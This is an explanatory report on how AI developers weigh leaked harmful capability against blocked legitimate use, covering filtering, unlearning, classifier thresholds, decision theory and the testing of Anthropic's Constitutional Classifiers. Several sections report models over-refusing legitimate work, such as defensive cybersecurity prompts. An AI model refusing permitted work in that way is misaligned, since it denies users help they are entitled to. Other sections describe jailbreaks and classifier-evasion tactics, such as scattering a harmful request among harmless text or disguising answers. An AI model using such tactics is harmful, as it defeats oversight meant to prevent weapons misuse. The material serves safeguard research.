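# How AI developers choose and justify the balance between leaked harmful capability and lost legitimate use

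## What are leakage and collateral loss, and why does cutting one raise the other?

Leakage and collateral loss are the two kinds of error that AI developers make when they try to keep a model from helping people do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Leakage is harmful knowledge or assistance that remains available despite a safeguard. Collateral loss is harmless knowledge, answers or uses that the safeguard removes or blocks. With any one method, a stricter setting usually reduces leakage but increases collateral loss, so the developer has to accept some pair of error rates, known as an operating point.

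A safeguard sorts documents or requests into harmful and harmless, and it gets some of them wrong. A false positive is a harmless item that it treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it treats as harmless.

### The errors in filtering, unlearning and refusal

Data filtering means removing documents from a model's training data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out knowledge related to biological threats, used a keyword search to find documents containing two or more words from a blocklist, then a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to select which of those to drop. *DETER* (2026), a study of related training methods, notes that a false negative leaves a harmful document for the model to learn from, while a false positive discards useful text. A developer who wants a stricter filter can switch off the classifier and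 drop every document the keyword search finds, but this also removes harmless pages that share the vocabulary.

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove selected knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. One common algorithm roughly minimizes L(retain) − λ·L(forget), where L is the model's error in predicting each set's text and λ is a number the developer picks. A larger λ gives more weight to forgetting. Leakage is the forget-set knowledge that survives, and collateral loss is the damage to everything else. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) calls this damage collateral forgetting, and derives a condition under which no small update to the model can meet both a target for forgetting and a limit on the damage. In the extreme case, the forget and retain sets are identical, so forgetting one means forgetting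 the other.

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to learn a refusal boundary between requests to answer fully and requests to refuse outright. Leakage here means harmful requests that the model answers, sometimes because the user has found a prompt that gets past the safeguards (a jailbreak). Collateral loss means harmless requests that it refuses in whole or in part. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training that suppresses unsafe answers more strongly often works by broadening the boundary, so the model also refuses harmless requests with similar wording.

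Refusals can also come from a safety classifier, a smaller AI system outside the model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers on the company's Claude Fable 5 model sometimes miss dangerous content, and that Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. That band of requests is the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones. Some providers reduce the loss of legitimate use with a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

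### Scores, thresholds and the trade-off curve

A classifier usually produces a score for each item, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the request or removes the document. In the notation of Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, a request x has a score s(x), and the system blocks it when s(x) > τ. Four rates describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches.
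- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, so it equals one minus recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* reached 98% recall but only 44% precision. It missed 2% of the hazardous documents, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

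Lowering a threshold can only add items to the flagged group. Some of the added items are harmful, which reduces leakage, and some are harmless, which increases collateral loss. If every harmful item scored above every harmless one, a threshold between the two groups would make no errors. In practice the groups overlap, and any threshold inside the overlap misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones. The trade-off curve is the set of operating points that one method can reach as its threshold or strength varies, from blocking everything to blocking nothing.

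The measured tradeoff between leakage and collateral loss depends heavily on the test prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a prompt filter at a range of thresholds and found that stricter ones blocked more harmful prompts but also more legitimate ones. However, the filter gave very high scores to most prompts from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, so it blocked almost all of them over a wide range of thresholds. For a second set of harmful prompts, the share blocked depended much more on the threshold. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could conclude that a loose threshold adds no leakage.

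Sorting errors also only approximate the losses a developer cares about. A hazardous document that gets past a filter may add little to what the model can do. The model may still refuse a harmful request that a classifier misses, and a fallback may give a decent answer to a harmless request that the classifier blocks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* similarly argues that the threshold that sorts prompts best may not be the one that yields the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals.

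### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A developer can easily change its error rates by picking a new threshold, but this moves the operating point along the existing curve, so lowering one error rate raises the other. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a safety detector for models that take both images and text, sets the threshold at 0.4 to keep false refusals low and notes that a deployer can change it without retraining the detector or the model.

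A better method can reduce one error without increasing the other. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from training data while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They varied each filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset, and measured how well the models predicted medical and biological text. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering did less damage to biological prediction. When a long, otherwise harmless article contains one medical passage, a token filter can remove just that passage, while a document filter must keep or discard the whole article.

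Shilov and colleagues improved the tradeoff in another way. They used two ordinary filters on Wikipedia, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge but also more general knowledge. Their own method kept the biology articles but confined what the model learned from them to a small reserved group of parameters, which they erased after training. At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained with either filter. However, the method made training on general knowledge about 6% slower.

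The curve also depends on the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, varied how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects, and ran the same three unlearning algorithms on each. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least shared structure lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with the most under two of the algorithms. Under the third, the difference was only 1.3-fold, and the margins of error overlapped. They acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too.

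A developer that reports fewer false positives may have built a better classifier, or it may have raised the threshold on the old one. Outsiders can't tell which unless the developer also reports how leakage changed.

### Why dual use keeps the overlap in place

Much of the overlap comes from dual use, where the same information can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask how to grow that pathogen. If they use the same words, a classifier that scores only the words gives both requests the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

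A developer facing such a question is setting a policy for everyone who might ask it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. If one of them is an attacker, refusing to help that person also means turning away the other 999. Anthropic wants its models to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could cause harm with them, and to help with others even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. Part of the judgment concerns uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. Telling people which household chemicals not to mix, for example, provides very little uplift.

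Schwarz treats the harmfulness of a request as depending on its text, the sender's intent and the context, which includes the sender's role and authorization. A security specialist who analyzes malware after a break-in and a criminal who adapts it for a new attack use much the same vocabulary. To see how much this matters, Schwarz trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests. The probes sorted new requests of that kind almost perfectly. Schwarz then tested them on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in similar phrasing. At their original thresholds, the probes for five models caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With new thresholds fitted to matched pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful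 requests missed and harmless requests blocked) was still 23% to 33%.

Some of that overlap came from the method. Probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. But the paired requests asked for different things, so a better classifier could use the text to tell them apart. No classifier can use the text to separate identical requests from different people.

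The remaining options are to get more information or to give a more graded response. Under trusted access, the provider checks users' identity or purpose and applies looser safeguards to those it has verified. Anthropic argues for this in cybersecurity, where a legitimate test of a network's defenses differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Graded responses are possible because, as Yuan and colleagues observe, a model can often answer a dual-use question safely at a high level. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests for this with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. The model should help fully with the benign version and give limited help with the ambiguous one, so that an honest user whose request is ambiguous loses some detail instead of the whole answer.

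### When misuse is rare

The base rate, the share of all requests or documents that are harmful, strongly affects what a given pair of error rates means in practice. In an invented example, people send a chatbot 100 million requests, and one in a million is misuse. A safety classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else.

| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (100 requests) | 95 | 5 |
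| Harmless (99,999,900 requests) | about 50,000 | about 99,950,000 |

The classifier stops 95 attacks and misses 5. It also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about 0.2% of its blocks are correct. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If one request in a thousand were misuse, the same classifier would have a precision of about 66%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its precision would be above 99.9%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such systems. For half the blocks in the earlier example to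 be correct, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of more than 500 while still catching as much misuse.

A threshold with a precision of 0.2% may still be the right one. It blocks only one harmless request in 2,000, and whether that is acceptable for stopping 95 attacks depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The average can also hide how unevenly the blocks fall on different users. Schwarz's probes blocked few of the harmless prompts in a standard test set but most harmless prompts that shared a topic with a harmful request. A virologist could therefore find the product useless even if the false positive rate across all users were 0.05%.

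### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor and change it. An open-weight model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it generates output, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that once weights are public, people can use and alter the model without the developer's oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says they can also trivially disable safeguards outside the model, such as content filters.

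## Which operating point does decision theory recommend?

Decision theory compares operating points by their expected loss, which is the harm from each kind of error multiplied by how often it happens. The policy with the lowest expected loss can block many requests that are probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost the bank far more than annoying a customer.

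### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless request costs C, that answering a misuse request costs L, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being misuse, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C and answering it has an expected cost of p·L. Blocking is cheaper when p·L > (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L).

If answering a misuse request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, then C = 1, L = 10,000, and the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The provider should therefore block a request with a 0.02% chance of misuse, even though 4,999 out of 5,000 such requests are harmless. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

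Only the ratio of L to C affects the decision, as Elkan points out. A developer therefore has to decide how many wrong blocks it would accept to avoid answering one misuse request, but it doesn't have to express either error in dollars or lives. The ratio can vary by topic. An AI provider can use a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about phishing emails, just as Elkan's bank loses more from a large fraud than from a small one.

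L is also an average over everything that might follow from an answer, and most misuse requests don't lead to a successful attack. If a successful attack is as bad as a billion wrong blocks, but an answer raises the attacker's chance of success by only one in 100,000, then L is 10,000.

### Comparing two settings

In practice a developer chooses a setting for the whole classifier. The classifier in the earlier example caught 95 of the 100 attacks among 100 million requests and wrongly blocked 0.05% of the rest. Suppose that a stricter setting catches 99% but wrongly blocks 0.38%. The total costs, counted in wrong blocks, depend on L:

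| | Attacks answered | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost if L = 10,000 | Total cost if L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Looser setting | 5 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5,050,000 |
| Stricter setting | 1 | 380,000 | 390,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | about 100,000,000 | about 100,000,000 | about 100,000,000 |

The stricter setting stops 4 more attacks and blocks 330,000 more harmless requests, or 82,500 per extra attack stopped. It is the better choice only if L, the harm from one attack measured in wrong blocks, is greater than 82,500. A developer that looked only at the averages could miss this. Averaged over all the attacks it stops, the stricter setting blocks about 3,800 harmless requests per attack, which looks worthwhile when L is 10,000, but the figure for the last four attacks is more than 20 times that average.

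In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, a move to a stricter setting lowers the total cost when

(increase in r)·b·L > (increase in f)·(1 − b)·C.

The base rate of attacks matters as much as the harm from each kind of error. If attacks were ten times as common, the stricter setting would be the better choice when an attack did more harm than about 8,250 wrong blocks.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, did this calculation with measured error rates. They attached a blank image to text requests, which made some AI models more cautious for no good reason. On three of the four hosted models they tested, refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts rose by 23 to 51 percentage points, while harmful answers to a matching set of harmful prompts fell by 5 to 18 points. If 1% of requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be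 280 to 670 times as bad as a false refusal for the added caution to break even. At 0.1%, it would have to be thousands of times as bad. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the added caution is worthwhile, because they did not measure how common harmful requests are. They add that the result would also change if it accounted for partial answers and for the other places refused users can get information.

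### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule requires the actual probability of misuse, which can be very different from a classifier's score. Developers often train classifiers on data in which harmful examples are much more common than in real traffic. Elkan's formula for correcting the probability when the base rate changes is simplest in terms of odds. On a balanced data set, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only one real request in a million is misuse, the odds fall to about 99 in a million, a probability of just under 0.01%. A threshold of 0.01% would therefore block only requests that this classifier scores above about 99%, which is far less drastic than it may sound.

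This correction assumes that the scores are well calibrated, so that about 99% of the balanced-set items scoring 99% are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that safety classifiers built from language models tend to be overconfident. The classifier that performed best on prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the smallest average gap was 8.75 points, and two of the most accurate classifiers were less well calibrated. With gaps this large, a developer can't assume that a very low or very high score is accurate.

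A developer can work around poor calibration if the classifier ranks requests in roughly the right order. Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by experiment. The developer tries many thresholds on labeled data, weights the errors by the real base rate, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total loss.

This works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that reasons in words before giving its verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false positive rate capped at 1%, the classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

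### When costs or base rates are unknown

Many developers can't state L and C with any confidence. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, observe that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". They compare the expected-cost rule with the Neyman–Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other. A provider might cap missed misuse at 1% and choose the setting with the fewest false positives, or cap false positives at 0.1% and catch as much misuse as it can. The Neyman–Pearson approach suits a developer that can defend a limit on one error but can't assign a cost to either. It doesn't require a base rate, because each error rate is calculated from only harmful or only harmless requests.

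However, a cap implicitly sets how much of one error the developer will accept to reduce the other. In the example, capping missed misuse at 1% forces the developer to use the stricter setting and give up 82,500 harmless requests to catch each of the last four attacks. The uncapped error can also become large, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates with COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants.

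Meeting the cap in a test also doesn't guarantee meeting it in use. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that classifiers tuned to a cap on sample data are still likely to have true error rates well above it. For instance, a classifier with a true miss rate of 4% has about a 9% chance of meeting a 1% cap in a test of 100 attacks. A developer that wants to be confident of meeting a 1% cap needs either a much larger test or a setting that misses less than 1% of attacks in the existing one.

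Under minimax, a more cautious rule for uncertainty about the facts, the developer picks the setting whose worst possible result is least bad. Suppose that L is 10,000 and that the developer knows only that misuse makes up between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 requests. Both settings do worst at the high end, where 100 million requests include 1,000 attacks. The total loss there is 550,000 for the looser setting and 480,000 for the stricter one, so the developer picks the stricter setting. At the low end, with 10 attacks, the loss is 55,000 for the looser setting and about 381,000 for the stricter one. That difference doesn't affect the choice because neither figure is a worst case.

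A variant called minimax regret picks the choice with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. Here that is the looser setting, which could lose at most 70,000 more than the best choice, against 326,000 for the stricter one. Minimax suits a developer facing a hostile opponent or a range of possibilities it can't weigh against each other. But without a credible upper bound on the base rate of attacks, it gives absurd results, because if every request might be an attack, following the rule would mean blocking nearly everything.

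Another option is to limit the probability of a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses such limits for AI and draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Suppose a provider will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, the 100 million requests are a year's traffic, and each answered attack request adds one chance in 100,000. The provider can answer at most 10 attack requests. The looser setting answers 5, so it meets the limit with fewer false positives than the stricter setting. If attackers sent ten times as many requests, the looser setting would answer 50 and break the limit, although its error rates would be the same. The stricter setting would answer 10 and just meet it. Unlike a cap on an error rate, a limit on total risk therefore requires a developer to track how many attack requests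 it receives.

This approach suits harms that the developer considers too large to trade against convenience, but it needs risk estimates that may not exist. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls explicit risk limits the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but says they are hard to implement at present. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate expected harm for two kinds of misuse. It produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, starting from an estimate that cybercrime already causes between $100 billion and $1 trillion of damage a year. It found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

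### Escalation and milder responses

A provider also has options between answering and refusing. Chow's reject rule, from 1970, lets a classifier refer doubtful cases to someone or something else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which either mistake has a loss of 1 and referring a case has a loss of c. The classifier then decides only when the probability of harm is below c or above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it refers every case where that probability is between 20% and 80%.

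With unequal losses, the middle band is lopsided. Let R be the loss from escalating a request, for example to a human reviewer or a more careful model, and assume that escalation always leads to the right decision. Answering has a lower expected loss than escalating when p·L < R, and blocking does when (1 − p)·C < R. With C = 1, L = 10,000 and R = 0.1, the provider should answer when p is below 0.001%, block when it is above 90%, and escalate in between. When misuse is rare, very few requests reach 90%, so almost every request the classifier flags would need to be escalated.

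The reject option therefore suits providers that can afford that much review and whose reviewers have information the classifier lacks. R should include the expected cost of any mistakes reviewers make. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also notes that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It describes an alternative that picks the two cutoffs by minimizing total cost along the classifier's trade-off curve.

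A milder response than refusal, such as a fallback, changes the sum by lowering C. If the fallback costs an honest user only a tenth as much as a refusal, C falls from 1 to 0.1 and the threshold falls from 0.01% to about 0.001%. The provider can then treat ten times as many harmless requests as suspicious at the same total cost to honest users. But a milder response may also give an attacker some help. Write C′ for its cost to an honest user and L′ for the harm it allows when the user is an attacker. It beats a full answer when

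p > C′ / (C′ + L − L′).

If C′ is 0.1 and L′ is 1,000, the threshold for using the fallback is still about 0.001%, and refusal becomes better than the fallback once p exceeds about 0.09%. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to answer requests in full below the first threshold, send those between the two to the fallback, and refuse the rest. If the fallback gave attackers nearly as much help as the full model, with L′ at 9,500, its threshold would be 0.02%. That is higher than the original threshold for refusal, so the fallback would no longer justify intervening at lower values of p than refusal alone would.

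### Do catastrophic stakes justify very broad blocking?

As L grows, the threshold approaches zero. In the running example, blocking every request has a lower expected loss than the stricter setting once an answered attack is worse than about 99.6 million wrong blocks. Someone who thinks a chatbot could help start a pandemic might well set L higher than that and conclude that no realistic number of frustrated users could outweigh the risk. Anthropic reasons similarly in its policy of declining some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. The distribution of harm also gives the argument some support. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so rare disasters can dominate the average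 harm.

L should include only uplift, so the argument goes wrong if it counts the entire harm of an attack. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm of each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Suppose an attack would be as bad as a billion wrong blocks, and the model raises the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 1.1%. Then L is one million, and the threshold rises from one in a billion to one in a million.

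Counting only uplift doesn't always make L small, though. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: AI can raise an attack's chance of success, let attackers launch more attacks, or put larger and better-defended victims within reach. A developer that measures only the chance of success will underestimate L. Attackers can also split a project into many requests that each add little, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging requests one at a time can miss this cumulative help. The lack of good evidence about biological weapons makes L uncertain, not necessarily low.

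Attackers may also switch to another model, in which case a block prevents less harm than it seems to. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups would take to find an adequate substitute for a model that its developer restricts. With Commey's illustrative numbers, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year there is a 39% chance that the attackers still lack a substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders do, so the restriction holds back defenders for longer. These figures are assumptions, and Commey stresses that faster substitution by attackers does not by itself make open access better. Opportunists, who wouldn't go to the trouble of finding a substitute, may lose almost all of the uplift when a provider blocks them. Severe misuse by such people can justify restriction even when experts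 can get around it. (For open-weight models, Commey also includes a cost for the fact that a release can't be undone.)

If every developer discounts L because its rivals are careless, each can cite the others as a reason to relax its safeguards, and attackers will always have a weakly protected model to use. Anterola and colleagues warn of this kind of pressure and propose common minimum thresholds. A developer could instead calculate L as if its competitors had similar safeguards, but it would then be accepting collateral loss now for a benefit that depends on what those competitors do.

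Broad blocking also reduces safety when it stops defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the objection doesn't depend on them. If one in every 1,000 wrongly blocked requests would have prevented damage as bad as 5,000 ordinary wrong blocks, the average C rises from 1 to 6. With L at 10,000, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.06%.

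A refusal often does limited damage to a human defender, who can rephrase the question or use another tool. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous defensive agent may not be able to do either. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for trusted access, which could let a developer block a broad range of requests from anonymous users without stopping as many defenders.

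The most general objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms can justify anything. If L can be as large as the developer likes, even a question about cooking becomes too dangerous to answer, as long as someone can describe a far-fetched route from it to disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. One proposed solution is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. A developer would have to apply the cutoff to the policy as a whole rather than to each request separately, because a one in a million chance of misuse per request means about 100 attacks across 100 million requests.

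Speculation about vast stakes can also favor answering. A blocked request might, with some tiny probability, have led to a vaccine that stopped a pandemic. A developer that counts remote disasters when it answers but ignores remote benefits lost when it blocks has chosen the result in advance. It can avoid this by requiring the same evidence for both: a specific route to the harm or benefit, an estimate of how much the model contributes, and a reason to think that people ask for that kind of help. Very broad blocking is easiest to defend for narrow topics that meet three conditions, none of which the size of the worst case alone can establish: the evidence of large uplift is good, attackers have few substitutes, and honest users lose little.

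### Attackers who adapt

The calculations so far treat recall as fixed. In reality, attackers can change their requests in response to the classifier. Researchers study this problem under the name strategic classification. As *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) explains, early models by Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and Hardt and colleagues (2016) treat it as a game in which the classifier's designer moves first. People see the classifier and alter their data as long as doing so costs less than they gain from a better result. In the notation of *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), someone whose true data is x submits the version x′ that maximizes

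h(x′) − c(x, x′),

where h(x′) is the classifier's decision, with a higher value for the result that the person wants, and c is the cost of the change. The designer trains the classifier on honest data but then has to use it on altered data. For an AI provider, x might be a plain request for malware and x′ a version that presents it as a classroom exercise. The cost is the attacker's time, plus any usefulness that the answer loses because of the disguise.

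A classifier that catches 95% of attack prompts in a test may therefore stop a much smaller share of attackers in use. Even by blind repetition, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent 5% chance of getting through would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts and a 90% chance after 45. With a classifier that catches 99%, reaching the same odds would take 69 and 230 attempts. Attempts aren't independent, and a provider that notices repeated blocks can close the account. But a stricter threshold may only make attackers work harder. If two of the four additional attackers whom the stricter setting stops try again and succeed, the number of wrong blocks per attack prevented doubles from 82,500 to 165,000.

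For this reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. The developer first estimates the risk if it did not deploy the assistant and the risk if it deployed it without safeguards. It then works out how much longer each route to harm takes with safeguards, and compares this with how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. A safeguard that a skilled person can beat in a week may still prevent most misuse by people who would give up after an hour. But it does little against the most determined attackers, who may also be the most dangerous, so a developer that keeps L fixed while tightening the threshold can overestimate the benefit.

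Honest users adapt too, and their effort is part of C. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* scores a classifier by its accuracy minus the extra work it imposes on qualified people. Campbell and colleagues found an example of this burden. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which defenders mentioned that they had permission or were taking part in the competition, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them up. A claim that takes no effort to fake is weak evidence of honesty once attackers know that it helps, while a credential that is hard to forge can remain informative.

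The standard model assumes that everyone finds the best available disguise. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) develops a version for people who behave less rationally, which may describe casual misusers better. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019), which takes spam filtering as its main example, models the contest as a series of rounds. In each round, the defender sets a filtering rule, the spammer responds to it, and the defender updates the rule based on the result. An AI provider in the same position has to remeasure leakage after attackers have had time to respond to each new setting, because the trade-off curve it used to choose the setting may no longer hold.

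## How are the two errors measured in hosted systems, and can both fall at once?

A hosted provider has to measure its two errors on different data. It can estimate collateral loss by running a classifier on ordinary traffic and counting the blocks. Real attacks are too rare and too well disguised to measure leakage this way, so the provider pays people to attack the system, or generates attacks automatically, and counts how many succeed. Anthropic has published both kinds of figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

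### The first generation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution" listing permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model generate example requests and answers for each kind, then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the model's answer after each token and cut it off if the score passed a threshold.

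Their main target was the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at many steps, so a trick that works on one question is much less useful. In a simple model of a 50-step process, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers cut uplift by five orders of magnitude. They call this figure illustrative because the model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard.

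Anthropic tested leakage in two ways, on two systems. For the first, a prototype, it invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted the answer as a success if it had at least half as much detail. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was far too strict to release.

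The second system covered only chemical weapons and was trained on more examples of harmless content. Sharma and colleagues set its thresholds using a version of the Neyman–Pearson approach. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

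Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38% therefore belong to different systems, and the system that withstood the attackers refused 44% of traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons. After five days, participants began to get through all eight of its questions. Four people had done so by the end of the week, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. The demo was in some ways easier to beat than a real product, because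 it showed participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

Success rates also depend heavily on which attacks the tester uses. Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers to about 14% of a sample of prompts from the prototype's human attackers, compared with 86% of the automated attacks. Sharma and colleagues think many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers on, the rate for the human prompts was 0.5%. Some of the highest-scoring human attacks got credit for harmless rephrasings or for very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist.

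### The successor, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with two kinds of attack that had beaten the first design. One scattered a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble. The other had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The size of the drop varied, so attackers might find others that reduce capability less.

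The first change replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. This made disguised answers easier to catch but required 50% more compute than the older pair.

The second change was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Because the first stage only escalates, it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Together with other engineering improvements, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, whose first stage detects whether the topic is biology.

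The third change was to replace the first stage with a linear probe on Claude's internal activity. While Claude generates an answer, it produces a long list of numbers, a_t, at each token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up:

z_t = w·a_t + b.

The probe uses numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't trigger a block. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. This heavily penalized a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, which matches deployment, where one flag stops the rest of the answer.

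In the final system the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage then combined its own score with the probe's:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Adding a second ordinary classifier to the first helps less, since the two share more of their mistakes.

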